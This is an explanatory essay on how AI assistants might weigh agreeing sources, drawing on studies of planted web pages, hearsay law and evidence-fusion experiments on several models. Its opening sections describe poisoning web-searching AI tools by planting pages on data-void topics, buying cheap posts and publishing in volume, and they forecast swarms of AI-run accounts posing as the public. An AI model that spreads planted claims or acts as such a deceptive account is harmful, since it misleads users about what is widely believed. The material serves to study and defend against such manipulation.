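In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) planted one page on each of 56 topics with few reliable sources. The page or its content appeared in 31% of the answers from three AI systems. Only 27% of the answers that used or cited it included any warning. Users who asked sceptically got only slightly better results.

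Both experiments show that an assistant can pass a claim on to users even when almost no sources appear to agree on it, though neither measured whether anyone believed the answers. If one page is enough, then when a user reports "I checked with three different AIs and they all confirmed it", all three may have relied on the same page.

### Why counting voices produces more of them

Someone who wants a false claim believed will supply whatever evidence assistants find convincing, provided it is easy enough to produce. Planted claims therefore depend on how assistants weigh evidence, unlike honest mistakes.

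When an assistant finds agreement on the web, the false-report rate in the formula for the nine experts includes the chance that an interested party planted it. Suppose, using invented figures, that several sites would agree on a claim 50% of the time if it were true, and 1% of the time through honest error if it were false. Suppose also that an interested party would plant the agreement equally often whether the claim was true or false.

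| Chance that someone plants the agreement | Likelihood ratio | Estimate, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 46 | 98% |
| 1% | 25 | 96% |
| 10% | 5.0 | 83% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 60% |

More agreeing sites would add little evidence, because someone who can plant ten pages can usually plant a hundred. Even if so many sites agreed that honest error became impossible, the ratio in the 10% row would rise only from 5.0 to 5.5.

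An assistant can't observe how likely it is that a claim was planted, but it can consider who would gain from planting it and how much that would cost them. Liu and colleagues paid a commercial service $14 and got 13 posts about another invented topic. One AI search tool cited one of the posts within an hour. Even if such a purchase had a one in 1,000 chance of working, it would pay off for anyone who valued the belief at more than $14,000. A government at war or a company selling a supplement could easily value a belief that highly. Hardly anyone would pay to mislead people about the year a small town was founded. Agreement among pages about the town's founding therefore deserves more trust than agreement among the same number of pages about the supplement.

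Now suppose an assistant multiplies the odds of a claim by 1.5 for every page that supports it. Thirteen posts would raise a claim from 1% to 66%, and a second $14 would raise it to 99.7%. A rule that gave each new page less weight than the last would raise the price, but as long as every extra page adds something, it pays to make more. Existing tools already reward volume to some extent. When Liu and colleagues published between one and 20 articles on each of six invented topics, the number of citations rose from 24 for the topic with one article to 128 for the topic with 20. (These were different topics, so the number of articles may not explain the whole difference.)

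Past accuracy is also a poor guide here. If pages of a certain kind have been right 90% of the time and assistants begin to trust them for that reason, people who want to spread false claims have more reason to plant them on such pages, and the pages may become less accurate.

Governments other than Russia's are also involved. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a Guardian investigation into a website that posed as an American think tank. An advertising firm set it up with Israeli government money, and it published more than half a million words in nine days. Control over real newspapers can have a similar effect. NPR cites a study in Nature in which models described China's government more favourably when asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers attribute this to the state's influence over Chinese-language media.

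#### What the silence of others is worth

If a network would publish a claim whether or not it was true, its pages have a likelihood ratio of 1, however many there are. The useful evidence is what everyone else published. Suppose at least one unconnected outlet would have reported a real phone call about a collapsing front 95% of the time. Finding only the network's pages is then 20 times as likely if the call never happened, which lowers a 50% estimate that the call was real to about 5%. DFRLab reasoned in much the same way about the call to Belgium.

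On an obscure subject, a lack of coverage by unconnected outlets is only weak evidence that a claim is false. If those outlets would have reported a true claim only 2% of the time, their silence lowers the probability that the claim is true from 50% to 49%. The assistant should therefore keep about the same estimate it started with, which is hard for a model that knew nothing about the subject until it read the planted pages.

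The most useful evidence is easier to produce for a true claim than for a false one. For example, a real petition has signatures that an auditor can inspect, whereas anyone can write that a million people signed.

### Crowds of accounts that nobody is behind

Investigators can at least trace who owns a website. In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, a 2026 article in *Science*, Schroeder and colleagues warn that coordinated groups of AI-run accounts could pose as members of the public and help make an opinion look widespread. Each account would have its own personality and history and would adapt to the people it talked to.

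This is mainly a forecast. The methods researchers have documented are simpler: networks that automatically translate and repost material, a fake think tank, and paid posts. The accounts that carried the $14 posts did have histories, but their earlier posts were about unrelated businesses, the kind of inconsistency that exposes such an operation. None of the studies of the Pravda network or of planted pages described here measured a change in public opinion.

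If the forecast is right, checks that catch copied articles will miss such accounts, as they already miss colluding outlets, even though a single operator decides what all the accounts say.

Faked agreement can also produce real agreement. If the first two people in the urn experiment are plants who say "light" whatever they draw, everyone after them will still follow, and the line will be wrong half the time instead of one time in five. An investigator who checked the other 998 people in a line of a thousand would find them all real and sincere. Removing the fake accounts afterwards would not undo the opinions people had formed by following them.

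### What too much suspicion costs

An assistant could avoid all these traps by believing nothing that lacks an established source. The NewsGuard and NPR audits wouldn't penalise this, because they asked only about false claims, and even a chatbot that denied everything would have scored 100%.

An assistant that rejected every claim found only on a few minor websites would do badly in ordinary use. Suppose that, of 1,000 such claims, 100 are planted and false, and the other 900 are honest reports that are right 90% of the time. Rejecting them all would avoid 190 errors but lose 810 true claims. If half the claims were planted, it would avoid 550 errors and lose 450 true claims. Suspicion is therefore much more useful on subjects where false claims are often planted. An assistant that applied it everywhere would mostly be ignoring local newspapers, hobbyists and eyewitnesses.

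An assistant that counted pages, or distrusted any claim with a single source, would also reject true minority reports. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher at the University of Washington, told NPR about conspiracy theories for which the only debunking was in Turkish. A chatbot found it and passed it on, but an assistant following either rule would have sided with the conspiracy theories.

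A source with an interest in a claim can still be right. Ukraine had as much reason to blame Russia for the damage to the monastery as Russia had to blame Ukraine, and Ukraine was right. An assistant also shouldn't treat heavy promotion as a sign that a claim is false, because then anyone could discredit a true report by promoting it clumsily. It should usually give a planted page no weight and judge the claim on the rest of the evidence.

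Alyukov and colleagues note that alarm about disinformation can make people trust accurate news less and support repressive policies more. An assistant that warned of foreign manipulation whenever it found a thin set of sources would add to that alarm, often without good reason.

An assistant can usually tell the user what it found without endorsing or dismissing the claim. For the call to Belgium, it should begin by saying that the reports all go back to one radio station's article, that neither government has confirmed the call, and that it probably didn't happen. For an unfamiliar supplement, it should say that it found only recent pages, which may come from the seller, and no independent test. This information belongs in the first sentence, not in the sixth paragraph, where Meta AI put its caveat, because some users won't read that far.

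## How courts treat hearsay about what a community believes

Courts have to deal with statements from people who are dead, missing or too frightened to testify. The rule against using such statements seems to date from the early seventeenth century, according to the Law Reform Commission of Hong Kong's *Report on Hearsay Rule in Civil Proceedings* (1996). American federal courts still exclude hearsay unless an exception covers it. Civil courts in England and Wales now admit all of it and then decide how much weight to give it. An assistant has roughly the same choice when a user reports the views of eight cardiologists it can't question.

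Whether a statement counts as hearsay in court depends on what a party wants to prove with it. A car maker can use customers' complaint letters to show why it cancelled a dealer's franchise, because the letters explain the decision even if the customers were wrong. The same letters would be hearsay if the company used them to prove that the dealer had cheated anyone. Similarly, what the cardiologists told the user is not hearsay when used to explain why the user stopped a treatment, but it is hearsay when used to show whether the treatment works.

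### Why American courts exclude it

Rule 802 of U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Evidence* makes hearsay inadmissible unless a statute or another rule provides otherwise. The Advisory Committee that drafted the rules explained why in its notes, which appear in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence, Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013). A witness can misperceive an event, misremember it or describe it badly, so courts prefer witnesses to testify under oath, in front of the people who will decide the case, and subject to cross-examination. Someone whose words are repeated in court by another person usually spoke them under none of these conditions.

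The committee considered cross-examination the most important of the three, though it described faith in its effectiveness as a "belief, or perhaps hope". An amendment that the Supreme Court of the United States (2026) adopted in April also relies on cross-examination rather than the oath. Before 1 December 2026, a witness's earlier statement that contradicted their testimony could generally be used to prove what it said only if the witness had made it under oath in a formal proceeding. From that date, the oath is no longer required, as long as the witness testifies and the other side can ask about the statement.

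Nobody on the committee wanted to exclude all hearsay, since sometimes the only alternative is no evidence. The legal scholar Jack Weinstein had proposed that judges weigh the value of each piece of hearsay against the risk of prejudice and wasted time. The committee rejected this and kept the traditional list of exceptions, because Weinstein's approach would give judges too much discretion and make rulings harder to predict, which would make trials harder to prepare for.

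The committee also acknowledged the main criticisms of that list, that it is bulky and separates good hearsay from bad poorly. Lord Reid, a British judge quoted by the Law Reform Commission of Hong Kong, suspected that judges had relaxed the rule just far enough to deal with each inconvenient case, "without regard to any question of principle". The commission recommended abolishing the rule in civil cases, after considerable criticism that hearsay should affect the weight of evidence and not whether a court hears it. Even the American system leaves some room for weighing, because Rule 807 admits hearsay outside the list if it is trustworthy enough and more informative than anything else the party could reasonably obtain.

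### What everyone in the village knows

Three of the American exceptions to the hearsay rule, all in Rule 803, directly cover reported consensus. The first admits a person's reputation among relatives, associates or the community on matters of family history, such as a birth or marriage. The second admits reputation in a community about land boundaries, local customs affecting land, and important historical events. The third admits a person's reputation for good or bad character.

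The committee took its reason from John Henry Wigmore, an American authority on evidence. He argued that on such topics, people are likely to have asked about the facts, and those with personal knowledge to have told others. The community has then discussed what they said, so its conclusion is probably trustworthy. In a later note, the committee calls this process "inquiry, sifting, and scrutiny".

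An invented example shows how this can work even when most people are only repeating what they heard. Suppose each villager has a 5% chance of knowing from experience where a boundary runs, and anyone who knows would speak up if the village had it wrong, and be believed. A false belief would then survive 36% of the time in a village of 20 people, but only 0.6% of the time in a village of 100. If a true belief always survives, the reputation has a likelihood ratio of 2.8 in the small village and about 170 in the large one. About 95 of the 100 villagers are copying, as in the urn experiment, but here the villagers who know the boundary can correct the others.

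If nobody in a community is in a position to know whether a claim is true, it makes no difference how many people there believe it. Whole communities believed the blood libel, the accusation that Jews murdered Christian children for their blood, but the murders never happened, so nobody could have seen them.

Rule 803 also requires a reputation about boundaries to have arisen "before the controversy", when people had less reason to take sides. An assistant can apply the same test to dated web pages. Agreement about a supplement's effects deserves more trust if it formed before anyone was selling the supplement than if it appeared in the week of its launch.

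The committee noted that Wigmore's principle could justify a much broader exception, but followed tradition and kept these three narrow. None of them covers a profession's opinion that a treatment fails. Wigmore's principle doesn't fit such an opinion well either, because a cardiologist sees how patients fare on a treatment but not how they would have fared without it. American courts admit passages from authoritative medical books, but only with an expert on the stand to explain them. The committee thought such books were generally accurate, because other professionals can expose the author's mistakes, but it worried that jurors would misapply them.

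### Three anonymous neighbours

England's *Civil Evidence Act 1995* took the other route. Under section 1, a civil court can't exclude evidence because it is hearsay, however many people it has passed through. The party using it should normally give the other side notice, and the other side can ask to call the original speaker for cross-examination. Section 4 tells the court to consider anything that bears on reliability, and in particular:

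- whether the party could reasonably have brought the original speaker to court;
- whether the speaker made the statement at the time of the events;
- whether the evidence is multiple hearsay, meaning that it passed through more than one person;
- whether anyone involved had a motive to conceal or misrepresent things;
- whether the statement was edited, or made with someone else or for a particular purpose;
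- whether the circumstances suggest an attempt to prevent a proper evaluation of its weight.

In the Court of Appeal case *Boyd v Incommunities Ltd* (2013), a landlord in Bradford wanted to evict a tenant for unpaid rent and antisocial behaviour. Its housing officer submitted statements from three neighbours who were too afraid to give their names. The tenant denied the allegations and couldn't question the neighbours, but his lawyer could question the housing officer. The housing officer said he and a police officer had knocked on doors and asked about problems in the area without mentioning any particular house.

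The trial judge accepted the neighbours' accounts because they came from separate households, nothing suggested that the neighbours knew one another, and the tenant had admitted using drugs and behaving unpredictably. The tenant's convictions for violence and intimidation made it reasonable for the neighbours to stay anonymous. But the judge rejected the claim that the tenant had allowed others to use the house as a drugs den, because only one neighbour's statement supported it and nobody could ask whether that neighbour had mistaken someone's identity. Post's *Law report* records that the tenant's appeal failed.

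Two of the neighbours had also heard from others that the tenant was dangerous. This was multiple hearsay, though his criminal record supported what they had heard. The Court of Appeal quotes an earlier case in which Lord Justice Brooke warned that rumours abound on small housing estates, and asked parties to trace, as far as they could, how a statement had reached the person repeating it.

Section 7 of the Act covers cases where older law lets a court rely on reputation, for instance to prove a marriage or a public right of way. It treats the reputation "as a fact and not as a statement or multiplicity of statements", so the people who repeat it don't each count as a separate witness.

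Weighing hearsay also has critics. Bastin, a barrister writing in Local Government Lawyer, complained of a "somewhat casual approach" to hearsay in eviction cases. Australia's law reform commissions considered abolishing the hearsay rule for civil cases but decided against it. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Hearsay in civil proceedings* warns that, apart from concerns about reliability, admitting more hearsay could make trials longer and more expensive.

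It is also hard to check afterwards how a judge weighed hearsay. The judge in Bradford never mentioned the list in section 4, and the Court of Appeal had to work out from his reasons that he had considered four of the six factors. The list also doesn't indicate how much each factor should count, so two careful judges could apply it to the same neighbours' evidence and reach different conclusions.

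### A message that passes through several people

Both systems treat long chains of hearsay with caution, which makes sense because a report becomes less reliable as more people pass it on. Suppose each person passes on a yes-or-no answer correctly 90% of the time. After two people, the answer is right 82% of the time. In 81% of cases neither person makes a mistake, and in 1% both do, so the second mistake reverses the first.

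The English clergyman George Hooper anonymously published an early calculation of this kind in 1699, in *A Calculation of the Credibility of Human Testimony*. Hooper imagined being told that he had received £1,200, by someone whose word gave him five-sixths of full certainty. This made the news worth £1,000 to him. If he heard it second-hand, through two such people, it would be worth five-sixths of that, or £833. He multiplied the chances that each person had been reliable, and didn't count errors that cancel out. The table applies both methods to links that are 90% reliable.

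| People in the chain | Yes-or-no answer is right | Likelihood ratio of the answer | Nobody made a mistake (Hooper's method) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9.0 | 90% |
| 2 | 82% | 4.6 | 81% |
| 3 | 76% | 3.1 | 73% |
| 5 | 66% | 2.0 | 59% |
| 10 | 55% | 1.2 | 35% |

The yes-or-no figures assume that people turn "yes" into "no" as often as the reverse, but people tend to exaggerate when they gossip. Suppose each person has a 10% chance of turning "some of them reject it" into "they all reject it", and nobody makes the opposite mistake. After five people, 41% of partial rejections are reported as unanimous, so a report of unanimity has a likelihood ratio of only 2.4, compared with 10 after one person. A report that only some reject it would still be completely reliable.

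A single unreliable link can make a whole chain of hearsay unreliable. If a yes-or-no message passes through two people who are 90% reliable and one who is 60% reliable, it is right only 56% of the time. Rule 805 of the American rules reflects this by requiring every link to qualify under a hearsay exception. In the committee's example, a hospital record gives a patient's age, which his wife supplied. The record qualifies as a routine business record, but the wife doesn't work for the hospital, so her statement needs its own exception, such as the one for statements made to obtain medical treatment. However, the rule doesn't limit the number of links. A chain of five, each 90% reliable and covered by an exception, would be admitted even though its message would be right only 66% of the time.

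Hooper also argued that separate chains could make up for their length. He calculated that ten chains, each decayed to half of full certainty, would together give odds of more than 1,000 to 1. He assumed that a chain either delivers the truth or contributes nothing, so ten could mislead only if all of them failed. If "half" meant that each chain was right half the time on a yes-or-no question, their agreement would not be evidence for either answer.

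The chains also need separate starting points. Ten of the three-person chains in the table would have a joint ratio of about 80,000 if they began with ten independent witnesses. If all ten began with the same witness, the joint ratio could not exceed 9, the ratio for that witness alone.

Copying a text is much safer than retelling it. Hooper estimated that a written record might pass through about 70 copies before losing half its credibility, compared with about 12 retellings for an oral one. Similarly, in English law, multiple hearsay can reduce the weight of a statement, but section 8 makes it "immaterial" how many removes there are between a copy of a document and the original, provided the court is satisfied that the copy is authentic. An assistant should therefore give more weight to a cardiologist's letter pasted in by the user than to the user's summary of it, though it usually can't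 check whether the letter is genuine.

### Which reasons hold outside a courtroom

Part of the argument for excluding hearsay depends on having a jury. A judge can keep a statement from jurors who might give it too much weight, but an assistant has already read the user's message. It is more like a judge sitting without a jury. One of the judges cited in the Bradford case observed that, for such a judge, there is little difference between excluding evidence and giving it no weight. A developer can still do what the American judge does by filtering what a model sees. This makes sense for models that can't discount reports properly, such as the small ones that moved towards a source's answers even when the prompt gave its accuracy as 0%.

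Other reasons come from trials having two opposing sides. The Constitution gives defendants in American criminal trials the right to confront the witnesses against them. This right is partly a matter of fairness and would remain even if hearsay were reliable. A missing witness also matters more when a party is trying to win. A landlord in a dispute has good reason to produce the neighbours, so their absence needs explaining. A user who asks about their own treatment isn't trying to win a case, so the absence of the eight cardiologists means little. Missing evidence means more when a company selling a rival treatment writes that "cardiologists agree" without linking to a survey.

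Courts also have to make decisions that are usually final, and lawyers need to know beforehand what evidence they can use. An assistant can give a probability and revise it when the user sends more information, so it needs a strict rule less. But it can't easily undo a mistake like wrongly deleting a shared folder, so if a user says the whole team agreed to the deletion, the assistant should ask the team first.

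A chat has no real equivalent of the oath or the witness's manner in court, but the concerns behind them still apply, because the cardiologists may have misjudged the treatment and the user may have misremembered or misdescribed what they said. Most of the factors in section 4 also apply without a trial. Coroners, who investigate deaths in England and Wales, hold inquiries rather than contests between two sides, but the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Law Sheets No 4 Hearsay Evidence* (2020) suggests that they use the same list. It also warns that some evidence may be too "tinged with false motives" to be given much weight.

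An assistant is in much the same position as the tenant's lawyer in Bradford, who couldn't question the neighbours but could question the man who had spoken to them. It can ask the user how they worded their question to the cardiologists. Eight rejections are fairly informative if the user asked "What do you think of this treatment?", but less so if the user asked "You wouldn't recommend this, would you?", because some of the eight may only have been agreeing with the user.

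## Rules for discounting agreement, compared on the same reports

English law lists factors for a judge to consider when weighing hearsay, but doesn't specify how much to reduce the weight for each problem. An assistant that gives a probability has to reduce it by a definite amount. There are several rules for doing this, and the probabilities they produce from the same reports can differ by 20 percentage points or more.

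### Why the reports alone can't settle it

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves that no rule can always be right if it sees only the reports. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and two reports both say that it is. Each report is right 70% of the time. The proof takes four steps:

1. If the second report is a copy of the first, it would have matched the first whatever the truth was. It adds nothing, and the claim is 70% likely.
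2. If the reports are independent, both would endorse a true claim 49% of the time and a false one 9% of the time. The claim is then 84.5% likely.
3. The reports look exactly the same in both cases, so a rule that sees nothing else has to give the same answer in both.
4. No single answer equals both 70% and 84.5%. The halfway point, 77.2%, is 7.2 percentage points too high in one case and 7.2 too low in the other. Any other answer is further off in at least one of them.

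The unavoidable error grows with the number of reports. If nine such reports agree, the right answer is 70% if eight are copies of the ninth and 99.95% if all nine are independent. A rule that can't distinguish these cases must be off by at least about 15 points in one of them. The error could be larger in practice, because this calculation assumes each report's accuracy is known.

A rule can do better on average if it also takes into account how common copying is. Suppose the second report is equally likely to be a copy or independent. As in the exam case, agreement makes copying more likely, here raising its chance from 50% to 63%. The right estimate is therefore 75.3%, below the halfway point. That estimate is still 5.3 points too high if the report was a copy and 9.2 points too low if it was independent.

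Bara calls a report that adds no information to the earlier ones an epistemic Sybil, after the Sybil attack in computer security, in which one participant poses as many. An honest report can be an epistemic Sybil too, such as a faithful summary of an article the assistant has already read. However many agents summarise, translate or criticise one document, their reports can't contain more information about the question than the document did. But a language model asked only to paraphrase a report may correct it using what it learned in training, and the training data is then a second evidence root.

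Comparing the wording of reports doesn't reliably identify the copies. Bara had a small language model write four reports on each of 200 fictional companies, sometimes from one document and sometimes from four. A program then grouped reports with similar explanations and counted each group as one source. Rewriting the explanations in more varied styles, without changing the evidence or estimates, raised the average number of groups by 1.43, while going from one document to four raised it by only 0.04.

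The styles were deliberately artificial, so the result doesn't mean copy detection usually fails. Metales and colleagues caught most reworded news articles by comparing names and numbers. But a program that judges by style can mistake one source for several, or several for one, and Bara found no similarity threshold that avoided both errors.

### Many readings of one document

Several reports that share a source can still be more informative than one. If several people read the same long document, each may misread a different part, and the average of their readings will be more accurate than a single reading. Bara calculates the gain in accuracy for numerical estimates with bell-shaped errors.

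Suppose the document's figure differs from the truth by an error with variance σ², and each reader adds a separate error with variance ν². (Variance is the average squared error, if the errors average zero.) A single report then has variance σ² + ν². Averaging *m* reports divides the readers' part by *m* but leaves the document's error untouched, so the average has variance σ² + ν²/*m*. The average of *k* fully independent reports would have variance (σ² + ν²)/*k*. Setting the two equal and solving for *k* gives the effective number of reports:

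effective number = m / [1 + ρ(m − 1)], where ρ = σ²/(σ² + ν²)

Here ρ is the share of a report's variance that comes from the document, and also the correlation between two reports' errors. *m* reports count as *m* independent reports if ρ is 0, and as one if ρ is 1. In between, the effective number rises with *m* but never exceeds 1/ρ, because averaging more readers' reports can't remove a mistake in the document.

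Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, which Bara traces to a 1965 book by Kish. It can also be used to calculate the correlation between judges from the number of independent votes they are worth. Kohli found that nine AI judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes on one dataset, which implies a correlation of about 0.39. At that correlation, no number of similar judges would be worth more than about 2.6 independent votes.

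Bara tested the formula with more than 20,000 calls to the small model. Each memo gave one part of a company's revenue directly, another as a percentage of the first, and a third as growth over the previous quarter. The model had to work out the total, which differed from the company's true revenue by a random amount in every memo, as it might in a real document.

A statistical program combined the model's reports into a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. When the program treated the reports as independent, the interval contained the true revenue 94.0% of the time with one report, but only 26.3% of the time with 32 reports from the same memo. The extra reports made the interval much narrower without making the estimate much more accurate.

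The error came from assuming the reports were independent, not from having many reports. With 16 reports, the interval contained the truth 40% of the time when they all came from one memo and 93% of the time when each came from a separate memo about the same company.

A second program knew that the reports shared a memo and applied the formula. Its intervals contained the truth at least 85% of the time, which is much better but still too low. Bara attributes most of the remaining gap to the model making similar mistakes each time it read the same memo. The model's reading errors had a correlation of 0.72, and when the program also allowed for this, its intervals contained the truth 94–95% of the time. Bara chose this correction after seeing the simpler one fail, but estimated the correlation from separate data.

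In this experiment, the memo accounted for 33% of a report's variance, so the formula would value 32 readings at 2.9 independent reports if the reading errors were independent. Because the errors are correlated, the 32 readings are worth only 1.2. A developer who runs one model 32 times on one document gets little more information than one report would give, at least with a model and task like these.

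### Six reports that all agree

Many reports are a plain yes or no, and for these we can calculate the right answer exactly and compare the rules with it. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) designed a test in which two independent sources each have a reading of a hidden fact and each issue three reports. A report usually states its source's reading but sometimes reverses it by mistake. Every report is right 65% of the time.

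Only the correlation between reports from the same source varies. The three reports err independently at a correlation of 0 and always match at 1. At 0.3, the source's reading is right 75% of the time and each report has a 20% chance of reversing it.

Suppose the claim has a 50% chance of being true and all six reports endorse it. The table shows how likely the claim is under four methods. The count-once rule treats all reports from one source as a single report.

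| Correlation within a source | Exact answer | Count every report | Count each source once | Effective-number formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.6% | 97.6% | 77.5% | 97.6% |
| 0.3 | 89.2% | 97.6% | 77.5% | 91.1% |
| 0.6 | 82.9% | 97.6% | 77.5% | 84.4% |
| 1 | 77.5% | 97.6% | 77.5% | 77.5% |

Counting every report is right only if the reports are independent, and counting each source once only if they are copies. The formula is close at every correlation but gives agreement slightly too much weight at intermediate ones. At a correlation of 0.3, it counts three agreeing reports as 1.88 independent ones, when the exact figure is 1.70. At 0.6, it gives 1.36 instead of 1.27.

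The difference arises because the formula assumes numerical estimates with bell-shaped errors. With yes-or-no reports, a few that agree make it nearly certain what the source's reading was, so further ones add little. At a correlation of 0.3, the second agreeing report adds about half as much as the first, and the third adds less than a fifth as much as the first.

The gap is larger for long lists. If one source issued ten reports at the same correlation and all ten agreed, the formula would count them as 2.7 reports and make the claim 84% likely. But the source's reading is right only 75% of the time, so no number of its reports can justify more than 75%. An assistant that uses the formula on a long unanimous list should therefore cap the result at the source's reliability.

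When a source makes two reports for a claim and one against, the exact treatment counts them as exactly one report in favour, at any correlation below 1. The count-once rule can go badly wrong in this case, depending on which report it keeps. Shao and colleagues' version keeps the earliest, which may be the one against.

This version has a typical error of 21 percentage points when the reports are independent and 11 when their correlation is 0.6. (Typical error is the square root of the average squared distance from the exact answer, taken over every possible pattern of reports.) Letting each source cast one vote for the majority of its reports reduces these errors to 14 and 3. Counting every report gives errors of 0 and 14. A developer who wants each source to count once should therefore use the majority vote, which is no harder to apply.

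### When the connection is unknown

Engineers have faced a similar problem for decades, since a robot may combine two estimates of its position without knowing whether both used the same map. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) warns that treating such estimates as independent produces overconfident results, and recommends a method called covariance intersection.

Covariance intersection takes a weighted average of the estimates' precisions (one divided by the variance) instead of adding them. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives the example of two estimates, each with a variance of 1. If they were independent, combining them would reduce the variance to 0.5, but covariance intersection leaves it at 1. The true variance of their equally weighted average lies between 0.5 and 1 if their errors are unrelated or positively correlated, so the variance the method gives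 is never too low.

The counterpart for probabilities is to average the log-odds. *On Pooling-Based Track Fusion Strategies* (2024) describes averaging rules as immune to double counting, since averaging a number with copies of itself doesn't change it. If each report makes a claim 65% likely, the combined estimate is 65% whether there are six reports or 600. The drawback, as *State Estimation* (2026) explains, is that the method treats all the data as totally correlated and can't use any independent information they contain.

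Knowing only some of the connections between reports still helps. In the six-report example, an assistant might know that the two sources are independent but not how the reports within each are connected. It can then average the reports within each source and combine the two results as independent evidence, which gives 77.5%. When the reports are unanimous, this equals counting each source once. The count-once rule is therefore cautious when the connection within a source is unknown, but it discards evidence when that connection is known to be weak.

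Economists have asked which rule gives the best worst-case result. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2021) gives an example in which health officials must decide which patients get a Covid treatment. Half the patients have Covid and half have flu. The treatment gives a Covid patient 30 points and takes 20 from a flu patient. A cough occurs in 90% of Covid cases and 50% of flu cases, and a fever in 50% of Covid cases and 90% of flu cases. Nobody has studied how often the two symptoms occur together.

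Treating everyone with a cough earns an average of 8.5 points per patient, and treating everyone without a fever earns 6.5. Treating anyone who has a cough or no fever would earn 8.75 if the symptoms were independent given the disease, but only 7.5 if every Covid patient without a fever had a cough and no flu patient without a fever did. De Oliveira and colleagues prove that no rule using both symptoms can guarantee more than 8.5. More generally, with two possible states of the world and two possible actions, relying on the single best source gives the best worst-case result.

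The advice changes when there are more actions to choose from. If there were also a flu treatment, the officials could use the cough to decide on one treatment and the fever to decide on the other. This has a better guaranteed result than using either symptom for both. Similarly, an assistant could rely on a cardiologist for a drug's effect on the heart and a kidney specialist for its effect on the kidneys, without knowing how their opinions are connected.

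These guarantees apply to a policy used in many cases, before anyone knows what the reports will be. The worst case can be worse once particular reports have arrived. Two reports that are each right 65% of the time might both endorse a true claim only 30% of the time and a false one 35% of the time. Their agreement would then count slightly against the claim. This pattern is unlikely without a specific cause, such as the biased line-up that made thirteen witnesses less convincing than three. An assistant shouldn't assume it by default, and using one source alone is usually cautious enough.

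### Telling four models to count once

Shao and colleagues tested the effect of putting the count-once rule in a prompt. Four models estimated probabilities in 744 cases at each level of correlation, with and without an instruction to use only each source's earliest report. The prompts stated how the reports arose, how accurate they were and how strongly they were correlated, which was enough information to calculate the exact answer.

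The table shows each model's typical error in percentage points, before and after adding the instruction.

| Model | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.6 | Correlation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 → 21 | 1 → 15 | 0 → 11 | 0 → 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0 → 21 | 0 → 15 | 0 → 11 | 0 → 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12 → 21 | 14 → 16 | 15 → 11 | 18 → 3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 28 → 25 | 22 → 21 | 21 → 19 | 17 → 16 |

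Opus and Sol made almost no errors without the instruction. When given it, they followed it faithfully, so their answers became as inaccurate as the rule's. The instruction made no difference when the reports from each source were copies, and it made the answers worse in all other cases.

Haiku gave too much weight to agreeing reports at every level. For example, it treated three copies as if they were 2.9 independent reports. The instruction helped it a lot when the reports were copies but hurt it when they were independent.

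Luna had the opposite problem. It often just repeated the starting probability, as if the reports hadn't arrived. The instruction improved its answers slightly, although only the improvement at a correlation of 0 was clearly more than chance. Luna rarely followed the rule, and when the rule's answer differed from the starting probability, it gave that answer in only 1 of 415 cases at that level. The instruction seems to have helped mainly by getting it to use the reports at all. (Luna ran with reasoning turned off and Haiku with thinking disabled, so their results may understate what the models can do.)

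At a correlation of 0, Opus and Sol gave the rule's answer in all 744 cases and became much less accurate, while Luna gave it in 165 and became more accurate. A developer who checked only whether the models obeyed the rule would therefore have reached the wrong conclusion. It is more useful to score a model's answers against the truth, both with and without the instruction, and compare the results.

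Shao and colleagues also tried a gentler note, which said that copies add nothing, that other reports from one source add an amount that depends on how they arose, and that the models should count neither too much nor too little. The note did almost no harm to any of the four models, but it usually helped them little. When the reports were copies, it helped Haiku much less than the count-once instruction did.

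Real reports don't come with a stated correlation. When Shao and colleagues replaced the exact figures with a verbal description of how dependent the reports were, Opus matched the exact answer in 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435. Both had matched it in all 998 when given the figures. The models lacked information they needed, so the drop isn't necessarily a failure of reasoning, but it means the near-perfect results in the table are a best case.

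#### Stating the rule and using it

Other studies also found that the same advice works for some models but not others. Krishna and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 repeatedly counted a second paper from one kidney-disease trial as independent support, but stopped when the prompt either explained how the two papers were related or gave a general policy for papers from the same study. Qwen3-4B made the mistake in every attempt with either kind of help.

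Zhang and colleagues found a similar difference when they gave three Qwen models an organised record of the evidence, then added a principle for weighing it. Adding the principle increased the two 27-billion-parameter models' responsiveness to the sources' track records by 39 and 47 percentage points, but the 9-billion-parameter model showed no comparable change. Even the larger models needed this prompting, although models of that size could nearly always identify the more reliable source when asked.

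A developer may get better results by having the model identify the sources and explain how they are connected, then having an ordinary program do the arithmetic. The program's answer will still be wrong if the model misidentifies the sources, but the developer can inspect that step separately.

### Putting the rules in order

The rules deal with different problems, so an assistant may need several of them for one message. It should first estimate how many separate sources of evidence the reports trace back to, then discount the agreement for any dependence between them, and finally limit the result by how reliable the reporter is.

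Suppose a user writes that eight cardiologists all reject a treatment. When the assistant asks why, the user says that five cited the same guideline and three cited an audit at their own hospital. The assistant starts with a 25% probability that the treatment doesn't help. The calculation below uses Shao and colleagues' model of sources, treating each doctor as a report.

| Step | Numbers used | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the treatment doesn't help |
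|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 25% (assumed) | – | 25% |
| Count all eight as independent, for comparison | Each doctor right 70% of the time (assumed) | 879 | 99.7% |
| Allow for shared roots | Two independent roots (assumed); correlation of 0.5 within each (assumed) | 10.2 | 77% |
| Limit by the reporter | User reports real unanimity 90% of the time (assumed) and falsely reports it 5% of the time (assumed) | 3.4 | 53% |

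Finding the roots means asking what each doctor relied on rather than counting doctors. The answer is always provisional because, as Bara points out, a record of where reports came from can reveal a shared source but can't rule out a hidden one. The guideline and the audit, for example, may rest on the same trial. If assistants give more weight to sources that look independent, people with something to gain will have more reason to hide how those sources are connected.

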